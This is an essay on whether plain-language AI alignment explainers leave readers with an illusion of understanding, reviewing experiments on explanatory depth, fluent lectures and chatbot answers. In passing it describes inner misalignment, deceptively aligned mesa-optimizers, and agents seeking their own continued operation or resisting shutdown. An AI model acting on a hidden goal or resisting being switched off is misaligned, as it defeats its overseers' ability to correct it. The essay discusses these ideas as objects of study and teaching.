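# The illusion of understanding among readers of accessible AI alignment explainers

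## What alignment explainers teach, and what counts as understanding them

AI alignment is research on getting AI systems to act as people intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, a particular community or society as a whole. People outside the field usually learn about alignment from plain-language articles, videos, books and introductory courses. These can leave people able to repeat an idea and sure they understand it, but unable to apply it to a case the author did not cover. Psychologists call this general mistake the illusion of explanatory depth. People rate their understanding of how something works higher before they try to explain it than afterwards. No published study seems to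 have measured this illusion among readers of alignment explainers, so concerns about it rest on evidence from related subjects.

### Training, reward and new situations

Programmers write an ordinary program line by line, but a modern AI model is trained. The model is a large network of simple processing units, and its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Training sets these weights. The model produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this with the next example. This is like tuning an old radio by turning the knob slightly, keeping the change if the hiss drops, and turning it again, without knowing what the circuit inside looks like. A large model has billions of weights, and according to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training uses billions or trillions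 of examples.

Later stages often use a reward signal, a score that goes up for desirable outputs and down for undesirable ones. A dog owner supplies one by giving the dog a biscuit each time it sits. For a chatbot, the score can come from people's judgements of its answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths solution is right. In both cases, the score is given to the output and not to the reasons behind it.

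That gap matters when the model is given inputs unlike those in its training, which is the question of generalization. *Inner Alignment*, an article whose subtitle promises to explain the subject as if to a twelve-year-old, gives a good example. A programmer wants software that finds cats in photographs, but every cat in her training photographs happens to be white. Training may then produce the rule "say yes to anything white with four legs". The programmer doesn't notice, because she sees only an excellent score. With that rule, the program would miss a black cat and mistake a white sheep for a cat.

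Two ideas from alignment research build on this background and appear in many popular explanations. Inner misalignment means, roughly, that a trained system pursues a goal other than the one its developers trained it on, although researchers dispute the exact definition. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. Theorems support versions of this thesis under conditions that the short definition omits.

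### Where newcomers meet these ideas

An accessible explainer is an article, video, book or course unit that presents an alignment idea to people without technical training in it. For example, *Inner Alignment* condenses a research paper, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for anyone who found the original too long or too technical. Scott Alexander explained similar ideas on his blog in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. Alexander illustrates the difference between programs that plan and programs that don't with a joke that a program for telling cats from dogs might, if it could plan, email the American Kennel Club for advice.

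Rob Miles explains alignment in videos, and the podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him in *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021) as a science communicator focused on AI safety. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) is almost 500 pages long and draws on interviews with researchers. Courses teach people in groups. BlueDot Impact, which runs the course *Technical AI Safety*, reports having trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. It directs people who lack the background to a two-hour introduction. The eight-week reading group in MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has separate units on outer alignment (the gap between what people want and the goal they manage to write down) and inner alignment, and assigns no work between meetings.

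Some of this material aims to do more than make people aware of a term. *Mesa-Optimization*, an explainer for imaginary ten-year-olds, was written because its author thought the available texts did not make the concept simple enough for a broad audience to understand thoroughly. This aim raises the question of what thorough understanding would consist of.

### An ability, and a feeling that comes with it

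In *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, the philosopher Petri Ylikoski (2009) follows Wittgenstein in treating understanding as an ability, not a sensation or moment of insight, though one may accompany it. Someone who understands a thing knows what depends on what, and can therefore draw correct inferences about it. Many of these inferences are counterfactual, such as what would have happened if one part had been different, or what will happen if somebody changes it now.

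Ylikoski lists several ways to display the ability. A person can intervene successfully, as a mechanic does when repairing an engine, or predict what will happen where intervention is impossible. A person can also explain, which for Ylikoski means answering questions about why things went as they did and how they would have gone under different conditions. Each of these comes in degrees, so a person who can repair a wider range of faults, or predict correctly in a wider range of circumstances, has a deeper understanding. Most people who use a computer understand something about it, so it is more useful to ask which aspects they understand and how far that understanding extends.

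Some philosophers say instead that understanding is having a mental model of the thing. Ylikoski allows that such a model may make the performance possible, but points out that we judge whether the model is correct by the performance, never the other way round. On this view, a vivid picture from an explainer doesn't count as understanding until the reader can use it to give right answers.

The feeling of understanding is distinct from understanding itself. Ylikoski, following the psychologist Frank Keil, holds that the feeling helps people decide when to stop looking for more information, which is useful because a complete understanding of anything would take forever. But people can feel they understand something when they do not, and they sometimes understand it without having the feeling. If a clear article produces the feeling too early, a reader will presumably stop looking too early.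 This is an inference about explainers; Ylikoski was writing about scientists, and he presents his list of what misleads them as a somewhat speculative set of hypotheses.

Two items on the list apply fairly well to popular writing. People confuse how much a hypothesis would explain with how much evidence supports it. Psychologists have found that subjects rate an event as more probable when they have a story that explains it. People also confuse understanding a theory with understanding the phenomenon it describes, though someone can understand a false theory without understanding the phenomenon at all.

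### Light is waves

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007) describes a false feeling of understanding he once had. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, read popular physics books as a child, including Richard Feynman's *QED*. At nine he was proud of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. Years later he came across the wave equation in Feynman's lectures. He could follow the derivation but could not see why the equation had to be true, and thought about it for three days until it became obvious. He realised only then that he had never had the vaguest idea of what a physicist meant by "wave".

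Yudkowsky blames a habit that schools reward. A teacher asks why the side of a metal plate facing away from a radiator feels warmer than the side facing it. The student doesn't know, but has heard the teacher use the phrases "heat conduction", "heat convection" and "radiant heat" this term, and offers the first as a guess. He calls this guessing the password. The words resemble an explanation and might earn a gold star, but they don't give the student any particular expectation about how the plate will behave.

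A student can meet his standard without knowing the equation. A student who only pictures something flowing, and so holds a match to the plate to see where the heat goes, has already connected the words to an expectation.

### Four tests on a metal plate

Ylikoski's abilities and Yudkowsky's complaint together suggest four tests for a reader of any popular explanation: whether the reader can restate the idea, use it to sort new cases, derive a prediction from it, and say how well supported it is. Heat conduction is a convenient test case because nobody disputes the answers.

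1. Restating. "Heat flows through a material from the hotter part to the colder part." Anyone who has just read that sentence can pass, and so can the student with the gold star.

2. Sorting new cases. The handle of a steel spoon grows hot in a pan of soup: conduction. Sunlight warms a face through a cold window: radiation. A curtain stirs above a radiator: moving air, so convection. A harder one is the metal railing that feels colder than the wooden fence beside it on a frosty morning, though both are at the same temperature. This is conduction again, out of the hand, and faster through metal. Success on cases that the explanation did not contain goes by the name of transfer.

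3. Deriving a prediction. Take a flat plate of thickness $d$ whose near and far faces stay at temperatures $T_1$ and $T_2$. The heat flowing through each unit of area is

$$q = k\,\frac{T_1 - T_2}{d},$$

where $k$ expresses how well the material conducts. Doubling the thickness halves the flow. With the faces at 60 and 20 degrees, the middle of a uniform plate settles at 40. And if the far face is the hotter one, $T_1 - T_2$ is negative and heat is running back towards the radiator, so steady conduction from the radiator cannot be what made it hotter. The student's password names the very process that rules the observation out. (Perhaps somebody has just turned the plate round.) This part needs no algebra, since "from hotter to colder" is enough.

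4. Saying how well supported it is. The formula is Fourier's law, which rests on measurement: it holds very well for everyday solids and fails at extremely small scales. The diffusion equation, which describes how temperatures change over time, follows mathematically once one adds the conservation of energy. So the law is an experimental finding and the equation a derivation from it. The standing of a claim is its place on this sort of scale, where the possibilities also include informal argument and analogy.

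Passing one test does not guarantee passing the others. A cook who reaches for the wooden spoon may sort and predict well but be unable to restate the idea. Ylikoski allows for such tacit understanding, though he thinks science requires more. Someone can also restate, sort and predict with an idea and still be wrong about its standing. That seems the most likely failure with a well-told argument about machines that nobody has built yet, because readers tend to confuse explanatory power with evidence.

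### In defence of learning the word first

A serious objection to *Guessing the Teacher's Password* comes from a commenter signing as Constant, who argued that children learn language by copying what others say, and that a teacher may say "light is waves" as the first step in teaching what waves are. Learning an empty slogan is then "merely incomplete", and the mistake is to stop there. A half-built office block is useless too, but that doesn't mean it was a mistake to lay the foundations.

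Yudkowsky's answer was "This is not innocent!" He objected that the child files the phrase under things known, where it feels just like ordinary knowledge, rather than under "hints about how physicists talk". Constant replied that this asks too much, because people who do not yet understand something are rarely in a position to notice, so it is up to the teacher to find the gap with tests good enough to expose it.

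Another commenter, brooksfoe, argued that Yudkowsky at nine had seen waves and knew they differed from currents, so the sentence did tell him something about light. The objection has some merit, because a child who thought of ripples on a pond could have guessed that two beams of light might cancel each other in places, and would then have been some way towards passing the third test. But Yudkowsky reports no such guess, and his own memory is the only evidence of what he understood at nine.

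Constant seems right that learning a word can be useful because readers can connect later knowledge to it, but this defence depends on a later lesson. A course can provide one, at least if somebody asks the participants to do something with the word. A reader who stops after an article or a video has no teacher to find out what is missing.

### What evidence there is

There is little direct evidence on readers of alignment explainers. The closest is a survey of 111 AI experts by Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which asked respondents how familiar they were with various terms. This measures self-reported exposure, so someone who had read one blog post might give the same answer as someone who could pass all four tests.

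The actual measurements come from other fields, mainly from psychologists who compared how well people thought they understood a device, a text or a lecture with how well they then explained or remembered it. One result is close in subject matter. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Chromik and colleagues gave users explanations of an AI model's behaviour and found that the users felt they understood the model but did poorly on the third test, predicting its decisions in new cases. These explanations covered one particular system, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that the same would happen to someone reading about instrumental convergence.

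Comparing a popular explanation of an alignment idea with the research shows what the explanation leaves out, and therefore what a reader could have got wrong. It does not show what any reader believes. Exercises and course designs also show what teachers in the field think learners need to practise.

The evidence also includes reports from readers and writers, such as the comments on *Inner Alignment*. *Inner Alignment* counts a maze-solving program that has learned to head for red doors as a case of inner misalignment, but not the white-cat program. One reader could not see the difference, since both programs had learned a rule that fitted only the training examples. The author answered that the maze program runs a search while the cat program applies a set of rules, but when asked how those two differ, admitted to having no simple way to distinguish them. The reader had attempted the second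 test and got stuck, at least partly because of the concept as the article presented it.

Another commenter checked one of the article's arguments with Evan Hubinger, who worked on the original paper, and learned that the article misstated the paper's reasoning. Several introductory syllabi were already citing the article by then. The author agreed and rewrote the passage, but anyone who had accurately learned the earlier version would have been repeating an error. Such anecdotes come from people who noticed a problem and wrote in. Readers under the illusion of understanding haven't noticed one, so they are unlikely to ask for help in a comment thread.

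## The experiments in which people try to explain how things work

In a 2002 report of twelve studies, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth and showed it with ordinary devices. Other psychologists have since found it in children and in people's understanding of mental disorders and public policies. Experiments published in 2023 confirmed that people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something, but raised doubts about what the drop measures.

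### How the procedure works

Rozenblit and Keil first taught participants a seven-point scale, using a crossbow as an example to show what shallow and deep understanding look like. Participants then rated their understanding of 48 items, including zippers and can openers, and explained four of them in writing (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024, *Understanding, fast and shallow*). Each explanation had to connect every step to the next in a chain of causes, so it wasn't enough to write that pulling the tab closes the zipper.

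After each explanation, participants rated their understanding of the device again. Next they answered a diagnostic question, which they could get right only if they understood the mechanism. For a cylinder lock, the question might be how to open it without the key. They gave another rating, read a short but thorough expert explanation, and rated once more how much they had known at the start. Ylikoski reports that ratings dropped strongly at each stage across several studies and that participants were often shocked by their own ignorance. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect of 0.49 standard deviations, calculated from two of the studies, which is about half the typical spread in ratings.

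A lower rating shows only that someone's opinion of their own understanding has changed. The written explanations are more direct evidence of gaps in that understanding. Keil (2010) writes in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that people who try to explain cylinder locks, flush toilets or bicycles may produce only one or two correct components, and may connect even those wrongly.

### Why devices and not recipes

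Rozenblit and Keil also tested knowledge of facts, procedures and stories, such as national capitals, how to cook pasta and the plots of films. People judged their knowledge of these much more accurately and were not surprised by how much they knew. If people exaggerated whenever a psychologist asked what they knew, the ratings for film plots should have dropped about as far as those for zippers. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people have a distinct kind of overconfidence about how things work.

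They suggested four causes of the illusion of understanding. First, people may mistake what they can see for what they remember. With a bicycle in front of them, they can work out a lot from the pedals and chain without noticing that they are relying on what they see. Second, explanations have levels. Someone who grasps that brakes slow a car gets a rush of insight and may wrongly assume that they also understand the brake lines and pads. Third, it is hard to test one's own explanations because they have no clear end point. An explanation of a lock can always go into more detail, whereas a person can either name the capital of Peru or not. Finally, people rarely explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

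Researchers still disagree about the causes. Gaviria and Corredor found in earlier work that the illusion was larger for topics people thought they ought to know about. When they tested this again on historical events, with 255 students, they found no direct effect either of this belief or of making students memorise patterns while giving their first ratings. Students who did better on a test of analytical thinking did show a smaller illusion.

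Education does not reliably prevent the illusion. In a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil that Gaviria and Corredor describe, graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field of study, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. So a computer science graduate might misjudge their understanding of an article about neural networks more than a historian would, though this is a guess.

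### Children and mental disorders

Candice Mills and Keil found the illusion in children in 2004. As with adults, procedures seemed to be immune.

Mental disorders are a more informative case for alignment because experts don't fully understand them either. Zeveney and Marsh (2016), in *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth in a Misunderstood Field*, had about 50 people explain devices and about 50 explain disorders, for example how the different symptoms of depression develop. Across both groups, people's average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.59 to 3.03. Ratings for disorders started lower and fell less, and after explaining, the two groups' ratings no longer differed significantly.

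Zeveney and Marsh suggest that people partly confuse what others understand with what they understand themselves. Participants agreed less that "we fully understand" disorders than devices, so they had less shared knowledge to mistake for their own. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. People who thought society understood a topic well also rated their own understanding higher, even after trying to explain the topic, when the illusion should have shrunk. The researchers asked about society's understanding only at the end, so the attempt to explain may have changed the answers.

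If the suggestion is right, readers should overestimate their understanding of alignment less when an explainer makes clear how little researchers have settled, and more when it presents the subject as finished science.

Their other experiment compared explaining a disorder with listing its characteristics. The average fell from 2.98 to 2.31 among people who explained, but barely changed among those who listed characteristics, from 2.97 to 3.02. So people can think and write about a subject at length without noticing that they can't say how its parts are connected.

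### Explaining a policy and defending it

Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, also found that after people explained in detail how a policy works, they rated their understanding of it lower and their opinions became more moderate. Neither change occurred when people listed reasons for preferring a policy. For example, someone might say they prefer a flat tax because it is fair for everyone to pay the same rate. To explain how the tax works, they would have to say how the new rate changes what people on different incomes pay, how those people respond, and what the government then collects.

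The result about opinions has not held up well. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio reported three close replication attempts in which asking people to explain complex policies did not make them more moderate. The studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers committed to a plan before collecting the data. The drop in self-rated understanding is better supported, since other researchers have also found it for policies.

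The distinction between reasons and mechanisms probably applies to alignment too. A reader can give several reasons from a good article for worrying about AI without explaining any step by which training would produce a dangerous goal. But given the failed replications, we can't assume that having her try to explain those steps would change how worried she is.

### Explaining something else

The usual interpretation of these experiments is that people who try to explain how a zipper works discover gaps in their knowledge of zippers. If so, they have no reason to lower their rating of how well they understand snow. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. They asked people to rate how well they understood six things, explain only one, and then rate all six again.

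Their first experiment used six devices and 240 people recruited online. In the second, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The third kept the control group and mixed devices with natural phenomena and political topics, such as how trade with China affects the average American. These are the average ratings on the seven-point scale:

| Experiment | Task between the two ratings | Before | After | Drop |
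|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explained the item rated | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | Explained a different item | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | Explained the item rated | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | Explained a different item | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | Copied a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | Explained the item rated | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3 | Explained a different item | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | Copied a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

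Explaining a different item lowered the ratings at least as much as explaining the item itself. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining a different item lowers ratings more, because the pattern varied between items. Copying out a text also lowered ratings somewhat. In the second experiment, that drop was about half as large as the drops after explaining, so part of the effect seems to come from answering the same question twice.

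Once the control group's drop is subtracted, explaining the item itself accounts for 0.17 of a point in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third, while explaining something else accounts for 0.25 and 0.27. The evidence for an effect specific to the item is therefore weak. In the second experiment, the difference between explaining the item and copying a text was barely significant (p = .046) on a test that counted only differences in the expected direction. Counting both directions would give about .09, which psychologists don't normally treat as significant.

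Two groups in the third experiment are especially hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. After explaining speedometers, people rated their understanding of speedometers higher but their understanding of all the other items lower. People who explained snow showed the same pattern.

One weakness of these experiments is that fewer people finished in the explanation groups than in the control groups, which suggests that some gave up when asked to explain something. If those who left were less reflective, the results would exaggerate the effect. Meyers and colleagues answer that the effects were smaller in the third experiment, even though selective dropout was greater. An unpublished 2015 manuscript by Scott Roeder and Leif Nelson also found that explaining one thing lowers ratings for another, but it had no control group.

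### What a drop in the ratings measures

Meyers and colleagues offer two explanations. People may hold many separate illusions, and failing to explain one thing makes them doubt the others too. Or people may be overconfident in general, with no special illusion about explanations, and any failed explanation reduces that overconfidence.

The second explanation doesn't easily account for the earlier finding that people accurately judge their knowledge of recipes and film plots. Both explanations depend on people failing at something, but in one of Roeder and Nelson's experiments, explaining how to boil an egg, which most participants could presumably do quite well, also lowered ratings for other things.

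Another possibility is that the task changes what people take "understand" to mean. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio waves work. A participant may likewise rate her understanding of a zipper highly because she can use one, then lower the rating once she sees that the psychologist was asking how the teeth work. In that case, she misunderstood the question but didn't overestimate her knowledge.

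In their second and third experiments, Meyers and colleagues told people before the first rating that understanding meant being able to state how each step causes the next. The ratings still dropped more after explaining than after copying, so a change in what people took "understanding" to mean can't be the whole explanation.

The procedure therefore gives good evidence that trying to explain something makes people more modest, but much weaker evidence about which thing they had misjudged. Suppose that readers of an article on inner misalignment rate their understanding of it at 5, try to explain it, and then lower their rating to 4. They might have discovered a gap in their knowledge of inner misalignment, but they might also have rated their understanding of it at 4 after trying to explain a sewing machine instead. To find out, someone would have to mark the explanations, as Rozenblit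 and Keil's diagnostic questions allowed them to do for devices.

### In defence of knowing little

Keil agrees that ordinary people's knowledge of mechanisms is full of gaps and contradictions, but he doesn't think this is a disaster. He argues that the same is true of scientists outside their own specialities. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the signals become a picture, and trust colleagues who understand it. A biologist who studies how cells move depends on experts in microscopy and gene regulation, who in turn depend on others. Science works because people know when to rely on others and whom to rely on.

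In a preliminary study, Keil asked 25 adults and 77 children how much various topics needed an expert. Some topics had a lot of causal structure, such as dogs that are good at hunting, and others had none, such as dogs with red collars. The youngest children could tell the difference only for man-made things, but by about age nine or ten, children answered much as the adults did. Keil suggests that many adults could not say what makes a good hunting dog but would still be sure that somebody could.

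In *Running on Empty?*, Keil adds that an interest in mechanisms may be useful even to people who never learn the details, because it gives them a sense of broad causal patterns that helps them find experts and judge their explanations. Accessible explainers could do the same for alignment. For example, a voter might learn from a video that an AI system can do well in testing and still go wrong in new situations. She doesn't need to know how training adjusts a weight to decide that independent specialists should examine such systems before release. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) makes a related point about scientists: every explanation is incomplete, and it is important to be aware that it is provisional.

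Keil's defence applies to a lay reader only if she knows she is relying on others and has someone suitable to rely on. A customer can judge a locksmith by whether the door opens, but a reader can't yet check claims about future AI systems in this way, and the researchers who make them disagree. Ylikoski notes that even scientists have to judge work outside their field by indirect signs such as reputation, and a lay reader is in a worse position. She can leave most of the predicting, one of the four tests, to specialists, but she still needs some idea of how well supported a claim is. Otherwise she can't tell how much to trust the person making it.

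The illusion can also make people less likely to rely on experts. Meyers and colleagues describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which people were told what most economists thought about an issue, or that members of the public held the same view. After trying and failing to explain how something worked, people moved further towards the view when it came from economists than when it came from the public. This happened even when they had tried to explain how a helicopter takes off. People who weren't asked to explain anything did not show this difference.

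### How alignment ideas compare with zippers

Several of the proposed causes apply to alignment ideas. Inner misalignment, like the brakes of a car, can be explained at several levels. A reader may be satisfied with the top-level summary, "the system learned the wrong goal", and not notice that she has no idea what happened at the lower levels. There is also no obvious point at which an explanation is complete, and few readers have to give one. A reader asked to explain how a maze-solving program comes to head for red doors, from the first training example to the first wrong turn, might well get stuck after a sentence or two.

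Being able to see a mechanism's parts contributes to the illusion, but this cause applies much less to AI alignment. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion to be most robust where people can look at a mechanism while explaining it, and nobody can see a goal by looking at a neural network's weights. An explainer may supply a substitute, such as a drawing of a maze, but whether a drawing has the same effect as a real object such as a bicycle is an open question.

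A larger difference is that the ideas in alignment explainers are partly arguments. An expert can say exactly how a zipper works, but instrumental convergence partly concerns agents that nobody has built, so no expert explanation could settle whether much of a reader's account is right. Of the items psychologists have tested, policy proposals are the most similar to these ideas, because explaining a tax that no government has introduced also means predicting what people would do. But participants can still draw on their experience of real taxes.

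Popular accounts also often present these arguments as stories, and people in the experiments judged fairly accurately whether they could retell a plot. A reader who feels sure that she could retell the story of a machine that resists being switched off is probably right, but retelling it only tests whether she can restate it. She may mistake her confidence about the story for confidence about the argument.

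Participants in these experiments first rated their understanding from whatever they had picked up over the years, whereas someone who has just finished an explainer has an expert's account fresh in mind. Rozenblit and Keil's participants had such an account only at the last stage, and they were not asked to explain the device again afterward.

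## The experiments on easy texts, smooth lectures and chatbot answers

People who have just read or heard an explanation may overrate their understanding because the explanation was easy to take in. Psychologists call this ease fluency. Fluency can mislead because a good writer can make one part of a hard subject easy, and the reader may assume the rest is easy too. In several experiments with articles, lectures and chatbot answers, people's confidence was a poor guide to what they had learned. But clear explanations usually teach people more than unclear ones.

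### Popular articles and the wish for an expert

In *The seduction of easiness* (2012), Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues gave lay readers scientific arguments that were either easy or difficult to follow. After reading the easy ones, people were more confident in their own evaluation and less inclined to turn to an expert. The researchers call this the easiness effect.

The group then tested published articles, in a study that Fradera (2017) describes in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers*. Seventy-three German adults imagined that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, for instance that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. Each person read four articles about such claims, two from specialist sources and two from the mainstream press, such as the tabloid *Bild*. The researchers hid where the articles came from. After reading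 the press articles, people were more confident that they understood the issue and less likely to say they needed an expert than after reading the specialist ones, although they admitted some remaining doubt.

Real articles differ in more than vocabulary. A tabloid may also leave out the details that would have made a reader hesitate. Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts’ Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, therefore changed only the wording. Their 43 participants were students in unrelated subjects who strongly believed that humans cause climate change. Each read four texts of about 240 words. Two named a human cause, such as methane emissions, and two named a natural one, such as cycles in the sun's activity. In each pair, one text was full of technical terms and abbreviations, and the other used everyday words. The students then rated three statements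 from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Fits beliefs, easy text | Fits beliefs, hard text | Contradicts beliefs, easy text | Contradicts beliefs, hard text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I can decide on what I know now | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| I want more information, then I'll decide | 5.02 | 5.63 | 5.30 | 5.33 |
| I want to find an expert and rely on their judgment | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |

When the claim fitted the students' beliefs, easy wording raised their confidence and lowered their wish for an expert by about a point each. The reported t statistics imply effects of 0.49 and 0.71 standard deviations of the difference between a student's two ratings, which is medium to fairly large. When the claim contradicted their beliefs, the wording made no significant difference. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that disagreement reminds readers of their limits much as difficult language does.

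The students also wrote to an imaginary friend explaining why they accepted or rejected each claim. When the text was hard to follow, about a third mentioned the difficulty. When it was easy, only 14% mentioned the ease for claims that fitted their beliefs, and 7% for claims that didn't. So people may notice difficulty more readily than ease, which would make it harder for them to correct for the influence of an easy text.

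If the result holds for alignment, the readers most at risk are those who already agree with an explainer. Someone who is worried about AI and reads a clear article confirming her worry would get no reminder that she isn't an expert. But this is a guess based on one small study of students and climate change.

### Is the extra confidence a mistake?

It makes sense for a reader who couldn't follow a hard text to want an expert, whereas a reader who could follow the easy version at least knows what the argument is. Scharrer and colleagues reply that both versions address the same complex issue, and that judging it reliably takes background knowledge neither version supplies. That seems right, but they measured how far readers trusted their own judgment and did not test whether the more confident readers judged any worse. Their results are good evidence about when people want an expert, but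 only indirect evidence that people misjudge what they understand.

The effect also depends on what people are asked. For *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) made animated videos of about two minutes each from four psychology studies. Half used the plain-language summary as narration and half used the scientific abstract. The 179 students, none of them studying psychology, rated the plain versions easier to understand (5.68 against 5.13 on a seven-point scale). Those who saw them were also slightly more confident that they could evaluate the study, though video type accounted for only about 3% of the variation in those ratings. They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information. The students rated their own comprehension and took no test, so it is unclear whether they understood the plain versions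 better or only felt that they did.

### Smooth and halting lectures

In 2013, Shana Carpenter and three colleagues showed students one of two short videos in which the same instructor explained the same scientific concept. In one, the instructor stood upright, looked at the camera and spoke fluently without notes. In the other, the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. Students who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more, but the two groups' test scores did not differ significantly.

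Because the content was the same, these students can't have been responding to a clearer argument, which makes the result better evidence of an illusion than the experiments on easy texts. In a second experiment, Carpenter's group let students study the script after watching. Those who had seen the fluent instructor did not spend significantly less time on it, so there was no sign that a false feeling of having learned makes people stop studying too soon. That possibility is one of the main reasons to worry about the feeling.

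Later work mostly agrees, including *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*, by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) also found that fluency biased students' perceptions of their learning from online lectures without affecting the learning itself. But in *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance*, Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues (2020) report that a lecturer's fluency can affect test performance too, so students who think they learn more from a smooth speaker aren't always wrong.

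### The physics class that felt worse

The best-known classroom result comes from two introductory physics courses at Harvard, reported in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019). The researchers randomly split the students into two groups for two classes, one on static equilibrium and one on fluids. In the lecture version, the instructor solved sample problems while the students listened and filled in the answers on a handout. In the active version, students first tried the same problems in small groups, and the instructor then gave them the same solutions. Each group had one lecture and one active class, in opposite orders.

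At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and then took a test of twelve multiple-choice questions. Across 149 students, ratings of learning were 0.56 standard deviations lower after the active class than after the lecture, but test scores were 0.46 standard deviations higher. A commenter on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog put the gain at about one more correct answer out of twelve, which is modest. But a student choosing between the classes by how much she felt she had learned would have picked the lecture, which led to lower scores.

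Deslauriers and colleagues think that students mistake the effort of active learning for a sign that they are learning badly. In *Students learn more from active classrooms, but they think they're learning less!*, Gelman (2023) finds it more plausible that students who struggle with problems discover how much they don't know. On his account, their lower ratings may be a good thing, particularly among Harvard students, who might already be overconfident.

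Students rated how much they felt they had learned, not how many questions they expected to answer correctly, so their ratings don't show which group misjudged its learning. Students in the lecture may have overestimated how much they learned while those in the active class judged themselves quite accurately, or the active group may have underestimated how much it learned.

The experiment changed more than fluency. The lecturers aimed to deliver the material as smoothly as possible, but their students also did not have to solve problems or talk to classmates. Still, that makes the lecture a fairly good model of an explainer video, in which the presenter does the reasoning and the viewer follows.

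### Explanations of an AI's decisions

Most of this research concerns medicine, climate, psychology or physics, but *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) is about explanations of an AI model. Participants played a private lender who saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with the model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would default. A table showed how much each fact about an applicant had raised or lowered that estimate from a starting value of 32%. For example, having three or more dependents lowered one applicant's estimated risk by 7 percentage points.

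The explanations were Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a result fairly among everything that contributed to it. For any one applicant, the contributions add up exactly to the model's estimate. But the model combines facts in complicated ways, so the same fact may count for more or less with another applicant, and someone who understands 16 separate explanations doesn't necessarily understand the model.

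To test how well participants understood the model, Chromik and colleagues asked them to explain it in writing and then predict its estimates for new applicants. They ran the study once with a moderator present and once online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the facts, and 7 meant they thought they also understood how the facts interacted.

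| Stage | With a moderator (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's estimates only | not asked | 4.33 |
| Explored the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Explained the model in writing | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Predicted new estimates | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Saw the correct answers | 3.73 | 3.64 |
| Correct predictions out of 8 | 2.85 | 2.66 |

Guessing would have given 1.86 correct answers on average, so people had learned a little. No group made predictions without seeing explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped. Online participants spent less than half as long exploring the explanations, did slightly worse, and were more confident in their predictions.

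Online participants hardly changed their ratings after writing an explanation or after answering eight questions, most of them wrongly. Their ratings dropped only when they saw the correct answers. In the experiments with zippers and locks, by contrast, trying to explain was enough to lower people's ratings. Chromik and colleagues suggest that self-explanation corrects people only if they are willing to make the effort. A reader who skims an article at home is probably more like the online participants than those watched by a moderator.

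Some participants had built general rules from a few memorable cases. For example, they decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another fact, such as gender, also affected the estimate. A reader of an alignment explainer could similarly follow every step of a story about a maze-solving program and then assume that every system that goes wrong does so for the same reason.

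### Asking a chatbot

Many newcomers now ask a chatbot to explain alignment instead of looking for an article. They can keep asking for simpler versions until the answer feels clear. They then stop because they feel they understand, even though the simplest version may have lost conditions that an argument depends on. An article's author might have insisted on those conditions, but a chatbot user can ask about them only if she suspects they exist.

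The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment on chatbot explanations in which 102 university students predicted how well they could explain the answers to four questions. One group first asked a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers the researchers had checked in advance. A second group received the same texts without a chatbot, and a control group received nothing. All three groups then wrote explanations and rated them.

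The gap between the students' predictions and their later ratings was largest in the chatbot group. The researchers also judged the students' explanations, using human coders and measures of length, variety of vocabulary and similarity in meaning, and found that the chatbot group's were less accurate than those of the group that had only read the texts. The drop in ratings would be weak evidence on its own, because people also lower their ratings after explaining something unrelated.

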